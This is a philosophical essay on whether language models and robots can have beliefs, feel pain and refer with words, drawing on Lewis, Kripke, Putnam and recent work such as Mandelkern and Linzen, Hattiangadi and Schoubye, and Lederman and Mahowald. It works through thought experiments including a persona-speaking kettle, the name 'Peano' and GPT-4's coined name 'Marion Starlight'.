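Lewis's account requires a kind as well as an individual. Suppose the makers train the kettle's model to speak, on request, as a gloomy butler who always says the kettle is nearly empty. When the kettle is full, the sensor puts the model into state W. In ordinary conversations, W makes the model say there is plenty of water, but when the model is speaking as the butler, W makes it say there is hardly any.

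| Kind we might use | Ours | This butler conversation belongs to it | The conversation is typical of it | Natural kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | yes | no | no | yes |
| All conversations with these weights | no | yes | no | doubtful |
| Butler conversations | no | yes | yes | doubtful |

If the kind is all conversations with these weights, and most are ordinary, W is the belief that there is plenty of water. The butler is then either pretending or like Lewis's madman, whose state has unusual effects. If the kind is butler conversations, W could be the belief that the kettle is nearly empty. Butler conversations are the better choice by the typicality test, and the other three considerations don't favour either kind.

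Lewis's remarks about calculators suggest a better way to decide. He treated a mass-produced calculator model as a kind, so being manufactured doesn't disqualify the kettle. He also warned against dividing machines into separate kinds when one description covers them all. One description is enough here: W carries the information that the kettle is full, and the choice of persona determines how the model reports it. The butler is therefore a pretender. This conclusion would be less convincing if he also acted on what he said, for instance by refusing to heat the water. If he did so consistently, and we had no better reason to choose one kind over the other, what he believed would be indeterminate.

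Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, argues that even after we have chosen a kind, Lewis's reliance on typical cases doesn't settle which mental state an individual is in. He imagines six mice. The first three behave one way and the last three another, so the natural theory puts the first three in one mental state and the rest in another. But if a theory may have one exception for each state, we could instead group the first two mice with the sixth, and the third with the fourth and fifth. Two of the three mice in each group would still behave as the theory predicts. We could make any of the mice an exception in this way, so there is no fact about which state any of them is in.

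The same trick works in any large population, because moving one individual from one group to another hardly changes what is typical. A popular language model may have millions of conversations, so we could reassign the state of any one of them. But Elliott thinks Lewis's theory has this problem for humans too, and he takes it as a reason to refine the theory rather than abandon it. One solution is to prefer theories with fewer exceptions, which he thinks causes more problems than it solves. Another is to prefer more natural states, but he sees difficulties there too. The second seems promising for the kettle, since "W, except in Ben's conversation this morning" is a less natural state than W.

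Lewis's populations also include ways that individuals might have been. He allowed that if people's brains differed enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and these alternative versions of him. We can't observe a person's alternative versions, but researchers can restart a model's conversation from the same point and see what else the model does. If a single conversation turned out to be the right kind, they could therefore find out what is typical of it.

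### Fool's belief in a machine

On a causal account like Lycan's, a machine has beliefs only if its states share the nature of the human states people attached the word "belief" to. If that nature is neural, the kettle has no beliefs, however well its model does in experiments. Its states only resemble beliefs, as pyrite resembles gold. If the nature is functional, the kettle might have beliefs, but scientists would have to find out which function matters. Lycan thought that believing involved storing a sentence in the head in a certain way. The experiment on recommendations, where researchers had to edit many places at once, doesn't obviously reveal anything like a stored sentence, though a network could store one in a distributed form.

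Because of the qua problem, the samples people used to fix the reference of "belief" don't settle whether the word names a neural kind or a functional kind. Ben has beliefs on either reading, but if nothing else determines which kind the word names, there is no answer to whether a language model can have beliefs.

Devitt allows new causal links to change what a word refers to, so if people keep saying for a century that machines believe things, machine states might become some of the samples that fix the reference of "belief". But people apply mental words very freely. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, mention children who attribute intentions to clouds, and adults who watched a film of moving triangles and described fear and pursuit. If every such remark supplied a new sample, "fear" would apply to some triangles. A causal theorist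 has to separate the remarks that extend a word's reference from those that are mistaken, and can't do so by checking for the right nature if it is still unsettled which nature that is.

"Pain" fits this account even less well. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, rejected behaviourism but agreed with behaviourists that we don't teach the word with standard examples. We could treat injured people as the samples, but their pain has both a neural nature and a functional one. We can't show that the functional one matters by pointing to an octopus, whose nervous system is very different from ours, because anyone who thinks pain is a neural state found only in mammals will deny that the octopus is in pain.

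### Whether a machine could hurt

A language model can complain of a toothache if somebody asks it to, but the complaint is caused by the request, not by a damaged tooth. On Lewis's account, pain's role includes responding to injury, distracting us from other things, and making us want it to stop. A model that only processes text seems to have no state that comes close to filling this role, so the account fairly clearly implies that it isn't in pain. A robot could come much closer. Suppose that damage puts it into a state that interrupts its work, makes it protect the damaged part, and leads it to avoid whatever caused the damage. If this state also did most of the other things that pain does, Lewis would have to say that the robot was in pain.

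Lewis would add that the state feels painful, since he thought being pain and feeling painful were the same thing. He also used a machine to explain what people learn from new experiences. He imagined a device that stores information and answers questions, and that also makes a template of any pattern it encounters so that it can recognise the pattern later. If the device has a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it lacks an ability, not information. He suggested that we might be somewhat like this device. On this view, a language model that had processed everything ever written about toothache would be like someone who has read all about Vegemite but never tasted it.

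For Kripke, a robot's state is pain only if it feels like pain, regardless of the robot's hardware or behavior. If there is a fact about how the state feels, there is a determinate answer to whether it is pain, but Kripke's account provides no way to find that answer. Experiments that measure what information a state carries and what it affects do not directly measure how it feels, or whether it feels like anything.

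Freire and colleagues point out that people judge whether something can plan and communicate separately from whether it can feel, and that the first doesn't imply the second. A language model's own reports are weak evidence of whether it feels pain. It has learned from the writing of people who do, so it could describe pain convincingly either way.

Suppose engineers build a robot that protects its damaged parts and complains about them, but the damage never distracts it from its work. On Lewis's account, it might be indeterminate whether the robot is in pain, and the engineers could settle the question by adding the missing effects. On Kripke's account, they could add all these effects and still not know whether the robot feels pain.

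## What the words and internal states of an artificial system are about

Suppose someone asks the kettle's language model about the history of logic, and it outputs, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Gödel proved this, but the output is a false statement about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano only if the name "Peano" refers to him. We can ask what would make the name refer to him without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

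If the name "Peano" referred to whoever best fits the accompanying description, it would refer to Gödel, and the answer would be true. Lewis's causal description, "the man I have heard of under the name 'Peano'", gives a better result for people. To apply it to the model, we would have to show that the model has some tacit version of that description, whereas the causal-historical account seems to require less.

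### Ants, a logic student and a language model

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares a language model's sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with the same words produced by ants that happen to trace them in the sand and by Luke, a friend taking a logic class, who sends them in a text message. The ants' trail is not about anyone. Luke has said something false about Peano, although all he has ever read about Peano is one sentence containing the same mistake. He differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

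Many people argue that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote "Peano" in those strings to refer to Peano, and that this history can settle what a later use of the name refers to, even if the later user knows nothing about that history.

In Putnam's story, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. If engineers on each planet trained a model, and the two training texts happened to match letter for letter, the models would be identical inside. But on the causal-historical account, one would use "water" for H₂O and the other for XYZ. Putnam said the same about people who lived on the two planets before anyone there knew any chemistry.

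Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models' words refer if the models belong to our linguistic community, but they don't claim to have shown that models do belong. Membership may require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should meet this requirement fairly easily, since they learn connections between words better than anything else.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to use the screen well, most of us would say that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and we naturally assume that he means something by "Get me out of here!", while critics deny that models mean anything by their words.

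### Does borrowing a name require an intention?

Kripke required anyone who borrows a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn this requirement against the models:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
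3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

They defend the first premise by considering ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean one. But what she said is false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. If she repeats a remark she overheard, without knowing which kind the speaker meant, the speaker's intention settles it, but only because she defers to the speaker.

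Sita doesn't have to think about any of this, because for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an intention can consist in a connection between a person's concept and her use of a word. Someone who reads about Peano acquires a concept of him, and this concept explains why she later uses his name. If she then names her aardvark "Peano", a different concept explains why she calls it that.

They give several reasons to think that models have nothing similar. A model cuts text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. "Bat" starts out as the same list whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, so they argue that this is what it intends to do, if it intends anything.

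Hattiangadi and Schoubye also criticise an earlier proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the information a model associates with the name comes mainly from training text about a famous boxer, the proposal implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

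This is a good objection to giving each name a single referent for the whole model. But "Muhammad" has the same list of numbers only at the start. The model's later layers adjust the list to fit the surrounding words, so the state that produces the name in a letter about a loan can differ from the one that produces it in a discussion of boxing. The name in the letter probably comes from the bank's records, which lead back to the customer.

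Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts that something must connect a model's use of a name with earlier uses, but denies that it has to be an intention. He argues that the model's design makes this connection, because engineers build models to pick up words and apply them as the training text does. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by speaking. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), defends the causal account against Green's alternative.

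*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't treat the text as language. It uses the text only as data about which words follow which, much as someone could count the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring what the author meant. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because ChatGPT said it was reproducing published accounts and not observing itself.

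The comparison with counting also overlooks that a model's use of a name follows the use of the writers it was trained on. If writers began to use "Peano" for a newly discovered planet, the number of "and"s in their books would not reflect the change, but a model trained on those books would start to produce sentences about Peano's orbit. This is the continuity Koch wants, but it may not be enough for reference. A parrot that learned "Peano" from a logician also has a causal connection with earlier uses of the name, and few people think the parrot refers to anything when it repeats it.

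Kripke's aardvark example doesn't settle whether a speaker must intend to follow the community's use of a name. Deciding to use a name for something new breaks the causal chain, but perhaps reference carries over by default when nobody makes such a decision. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves think it plausible that a speaker needs some implicit intention of this kind. They leave open whether models can have one, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

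If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a language model's text means nothing, we still need to explain why people learn so much from it. They say readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and give it "ersatz meaning". When a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", readers take the word to mean the animals because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false.

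Ersatz meaning and borrowed reference can have different implications for whether a reader has misunderstood a sentence. Suppose Ben thinks "Peano" is another name for Gödel, so he takes the kettle's sentence to be true. He has misunderstood it on the causal-historical account, whereas on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account he has picked up a false belief about a name, but there was nothing to misunderstand.

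### What the designers had in mind

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that a model's sentences are true or false because of its designers' intentions. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees has no intentions, but it gives the temperature because people designed it to. The essay's author shares the name Samuel, and an email account, with his son. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers built it to answer questions with true sentences. If an exact copy arose by accident, without any training on human writing, its sentences would be neither true nor false.

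This could supply the missing intention, but the causal chain is still needed. The designers have never heard of most of the people their model mentions, so they can have only a general intention, roughly that its words should mean what they mean in English. "Peano" then refers to Peano because English speakers have used it for him, and the causal-historical account explains how they came to do so.

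Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a different problem by imagining that one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another builds the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot produces meaningful text. Someone who thinks that design matters could accept this, since two objects of the same shape can have different functions if people made them for different purposes. But if both models produce the same false sentence about Peano, it is hard to believe that only one has made a mistake about him.

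### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models are like libraries or photocopiers and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, even if the page blew into a faulty copier. Its reference is derivative, meaning that it is inherited from what an author wrote.

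Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and copying words isn't enough to give those sentences meaning. If a program picked words at random and happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would have a derivative meaning but the sentence would have none, because only luck put the words together. Modern models differ because their output depends on whether their training text is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore be meaningful even when they are false, such as "Plato was born in 1564".

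Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models don't respond to intelligibility itself. Suppose people spoke English*, which has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on their writing would be identical to one trained on ours. This is true, but English* is as intelligible to its speakers as English is to us, so the example doesn't test Lederman and Mahowald's claim. A causal theorist would also expect the two models to be identical, since the models on Earth and Twin Earth are too.

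Names that a model invents are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the reaction against the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If so, it can't have inherited this reference, because nobody had called him that before. In another example, a model makes a picture out of typed characters, names the parts it has just created, and then describes the picture.

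Lederman and Mahowald looked for human intentions that could explain how a new name in a model's text refers to someone. The people who rate a model's answers during training have intentions, but models that have never received such ratings also produce text that seems meaningful. The person who wrote the prompt may intend the new name to refer to whomever the text describes, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. Readers can interpret the name, but they can also interpret words that wind happens to form in sand. It also isn't enough that readers learn something from the text. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only on the night before a rainy day, we could predict rain from the croak, but the frogs wouldn't be saying "rain".

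If models have intentions of their own, GPT-4 could introduce the name "Marion Starlight" as a person would, by intending to use it for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism makes it easier to accept that models have intentions, because on that view a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions about many situations, and those predictions are fairly easy to work out. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict these answers from the model's weights, but it is far easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes what we told it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have attitudes, though they have some sympathy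 with the view that such names merely seem to refer.

The evidence may be weaker than they suggest, because a description could help determine what the name refers to. The passage about Marion Starlight is like the detective's story about X, Y and Z. It introduces a name and describes what its bearer did, and on Lewis's account the name then refers to whoever best fits the description. Someone has to put the story forward, but no one needs to have had Robespierre in mind.

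The passage also may not single out Robespierre. Much of it fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. We could test whether GPT-4 had chosen one of them before inventing the name by asking where Marion Starlight was born, then restarting the conversation from the same point and asking again. We would expect "Arras" if it had chosen Robespierre and "Decize" if it had chosen Saint-Just. If the answers varied between the two towns, the model probably hadn't chosen anyone when it wrote the name, and attributing an intention to it would not tell us whom the name referred to.

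### Interpreting a model as we interpreted Karl

Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about Karl. Researchers are much closer to this with a language model than with a person, since they can inspect all the model's weights and run it again on any input. But Lewis's principles for getting from physical facts to beliefs and desires assume that the subject is much like us, and some of them are less useful for a model.

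Perception is the clearest example. We rejected the idea that Mary wanted mud because she could see the soup and was pleased with it. A model that processes only text sees nothing. Suppose such a model accepts a bet that wins two points if a patient is ill and loses one if the patient is well. We can explain this in two ways:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model takes "ill" to mean | ill | well |
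| What it takes "well" to mean | well | ill |
| How likely it thinks it is that the patient is ill | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| What it thinks the bet pays | 2 if ill, −1 if well | 2 if well, −1 if ill |
| Expected points | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 |

A doctor who swapped the meanings of "ill" and "well" would soon discover the mistake at a patient's bedside, but the model would never detect it, because it would misread every case history in the same way. Naturalness doesn't help much either, since being well is almost as natural as being ill. But the people who wrote the training text used "ill" for patients who were ill. An interpreter can rule out the swap only by counting this history as part of what gives the model's states their content. History would then play part of the role that perception plays for Karl. A kettle with a water sensor is easier to interpret, because water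 affects its states directly.

Shared desires also give less help. Lewis expected Karl to want roughly what we would have wanted if we had lived his life, but a model has not lived a life like ours. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires. If they are right, a method that works out beliefs and desires together can't be applied. If they are wrong, too many combinations of belief and desire may fit what the model writes. It might have written that Peano proved the theorem because it wanted to tell the truth and believed that he did. It might have wanted to write what a typical author would write, and believed that a typical author would make this mistake. Or it might have known that Gödel proved the theorem and been playing a careless student.

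If Karl had written the sentence, we would normally ignore the last two explanations, but we have to consider them for a model because engineers train models to predict text and users ask them to play parts. If the model gives the same answer when we tell it that accuracy matters, and accepts a bet on Peano, the first explanation becomes more likely.

Lewis's method also assumes that Karl is one person whose beliefs fit together. With a model, we have to choose whether to treat the weights, a conversation or a persona as the believer, and their answers may conflict. Lederman and Mahowald think a model can have beliefs despite some inconsistency, just as people do. But if it gave radically inconsistent answers to every question about Lu, we couldn't say it believed anything about Lu. If it did this on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all. Inconsistent answers therefore tend to leave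 a model with fewer beliefs, while a lack of perception makes it harder to say what its beliefs are about.

These problems affect the model's words less than its thoughts. On Lewis's theory of language, English pairs strings of words with meanings, and a convention of truthfulness and trust makes it our language. The string "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" has its meaning in English whoever or whatever produces it, and the same is true of the ants' trail. But we have reasons to treat the model as using English, such as how it learned and how it answers, and no reason to treat the ants that way. It is harder to say whether the model is a party to the convention, because it would have to try to speak truly.

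### Contents unlike ours

So far we have assumed that if the model's words mean anything, they mean what ours do. Cappelen and Dever question this assumption. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic reports to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor that includes some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, and we have no word for what these have in common. A more extreme system might make maps by methods that it keeps revising, until nobody could recognise the results as maps.

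Cappelen and Dever add that ordinary English sentences can have unfamiliar contents when an AI system produces them. When a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the output may not mean that Lucie is high risk. They suggest that GPT-3's sentences, if they meant anything, might express complicated constraints on probabilities instead of claims that are true or false.

An artificial system's words could also get their reference in an unfamiliar way. GPT-3 learned from web pages archived by Common Crawl, so Cappelen and Dever wonder whether the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white".

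If an artificial system's words can get their contents in a different way from ours, it may seem that anything could have contents. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no intentions and belongs to no linguistic community, he replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. To exclude such claims, Cappelen and Dever ask what contents are for. They compare contents with recessions. A society without banks or wages could have a recession if people bartered less, but not if they all needed haircuts, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity. Similarly, a relation can give words their contents only if those contents can do the sort of thing we need contents to do. Causal chains suit human names because we use names to pass on information about distant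 things.

By this standard, the suggestion about Common Crawl doesn't look very promising for "Peano". People ask a model about Peano to learn about Peano, and the answers would be useless to them if the name were connected with something else because of how an archive stores web pages. Cappelen and Dever offered the suggestion only as an example of how different the relation could be, and it might be more plausible for outputs that nobody uses in this way.

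Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, accepts that other languages could work very differently from ours but objects to how Cappelen and Dever explain this. They say that one fact makes "Aristotle" refer to Aristotle, that a further fact explains why the first has this effect, and that we can ask for a further explanation each time, without end. Eklund doubts that meaning could depend on an endless series of facts. He prefers to distinguish a general theory, which says what gives words their meaning in every possible language, from theories about particular languages. A principle about the purpose of contents can belong to the general theory, and we don't need another theory above it.

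Eklund also thinks we didn't need AI to show that existing theories are too narrow. Donald Davidson had already imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that comes into existence by chance. Swampman seems to have thoughts but has no evolutionary history, so a theory that requires such a history can't cover every possible thinker.

AI is more relevant to what Eklund calls alien languages, which differ from ours in structure. A language is alien in this sense only if its sentences consist of something other than the familiar kinds of expression, or describe things without being true or false. An unfamiliar word like "grue" isn't enough. It can be hard to tell whether a language is alien. "Socrates Plato" looks alien, but in some language it might mean that Socrates is Plato. A model's sentences could also look like English but have a different structure, if the model processes language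 very differently from us. Eklund calls this speculation and thinks it may well be most reasonable to suppose that the sentences mean what ours mean. He sees less reason to expect this of a language that an AI system developed by itself.

### What goes on inside the network

A model's output can differ in content from its internal states. When the kettle's model speaks as a gloomy butler, its state W carries the information that the kettle is full, but its output describes the kettle as nearly empty. A model could also produce the name "Peano", with its usual reference, without any internal state that represents Peano.

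Two of the explanations we gave for words don't apply directly to internal states. No community used these states before the model did, so their reference can't be borrowed from earlier users. The designers also didn't choose what each state would represent, because the states developed during training.

Perhaps the relations among the states are enough. Some philosophers think that a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, and Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have used this idea to defend the claim that models' words have meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that one structure can have many interpretations, even for a word as simple as "and". We can illustrate this with an electronic component that has two inputs and one output:

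| First input | Second input | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| low | high | low | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| high | low | low | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| high | high | high | true, true: true | false, false: false |

If a circuit component outputs high voltage only when both its inputs are high, it computes "and" if high voltage means true, and "or" if low voltage means true. Its internal workings don't determine which function it computes. A large network has a far richer structure, but a one-to-one reshuffle of everything its states might represent would preserve that structure too. If nothing else fixed content, what those states represent would be radically indeterminate.

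Outside causes can exclude most of these interpretations. In a 2026 experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a model had to find a key in a grid, and probes could detect information about the model's position. This is a good reason to think some internal state was about the position and not about the French Revolution, but it doesn't tell us exactly what the state represented. The probe was often off by one step, so the state could have represented the exact position and often been wrong, or the rough position and usually been right. The probe may also have misread a state that was more accurate than it seemed.

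The model also got all its information about the grid from text, so its state may have represented either a position in the grid or something about the text that described it. This is the qua problem again, and training doesn't obviously solve it. On a view like Ruth Millikan's, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and training might give states functions in roughly the way natural selection does. But if tracking positions and tracking descriptions of positions always helped the model equally, training could not have favoured one over the other.

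How a model uses a state is further evidence of what the state represents. In the 2026 work on models that make recommendations, editing a decoded belief in some upper layers had no effect. The states in those layers represented something if carrying information is enough for representation, but not if the system must also use the information. Lewis would probably have required use, since he held that what a state does is part of what makes it a belief. Use can also reduce indeterminacy. If a model regularly bumped into walls just as it would if it had misjudged its position by one step, we would have some reason to think that it represented exact positions, sometimes wrongly.

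### A borrowed name, a coined name and an internal state

The table applies each account to the name "Peano", the name "Marion Starlight" and the state that carried information about the grid.

| What fixes reference or content | "Peano" | "Marion Starlight" | State about the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the text | determinate, but possibly the wrong man | moderately indeterminate if several people fit equally well | none |
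| A causal history, with no intention required | determinate | none, unless the model can start a chain | moderately indeterminate |
| A causal history and an intention to defer, which models lack | none | none | none |
| The designers' general intentions | determinate, with the help of the name's history | moderately indeterminate if several people fit equally well | none |
| The best interpretation of the model | determinate if history counts, otherwise possibly radically indeterminate | determinate if the model had chosen someone, otherwise moderately indeterminate or none | moderately indeterminate |
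| Relations among internal states alone | radically indeterminate | radically indeterminate | radically indeterminate |

The third row gives Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view. Its last entry depends on their claim that a model's lists of numbers carry no information about what words stand for. The experiments on decoding and editing internal states are evidence against this claim, but only for positions in a grid. They don't show that a model intends to defer, so someone could change the last entry without changing the other two.

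A causal history easily settles what "Peano" refers to because nearly everyone uses the name for the same man. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that models learn from many linguistic communities, so their words could have much less determinate reference than ours. "Football", for instance, refers to different games in Britain and America. Context often shows which game a sentence is about, but when it doesn't, a model's "football" may be moderately indeterminate between them. A British speaker's "football" usually refers to only one of the games because she belongs mainly to one community.

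The accounts differ on whether anyone must have a particular person in mind for "Marion Starlight" to refer. If a description is enough, the name can refer even if the model has no mind, though perhaps to more than one man. If an intention is necessary, we have to find out whether the model had chosen someone. It is easier to settle what the model's words for the parts of the typed picture refer to, since its description may fit only one shape on the page.

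Cappelen and Dever's proposal has no row in the table because it doesn't specify which relation fixes content in any particular system. On their proposal, all three items could have determinate contents that we can't express. This is least likely for "Peano", which people wrote before the model did and still read as a name for Peano. Nobody reads the internal state as a word, so we have less reason to expect its content to match any of our concepts, such as "two squares from the door". A probe trained to look for positions can output only positions, even if the state stands for something we have never thought to distinguish.
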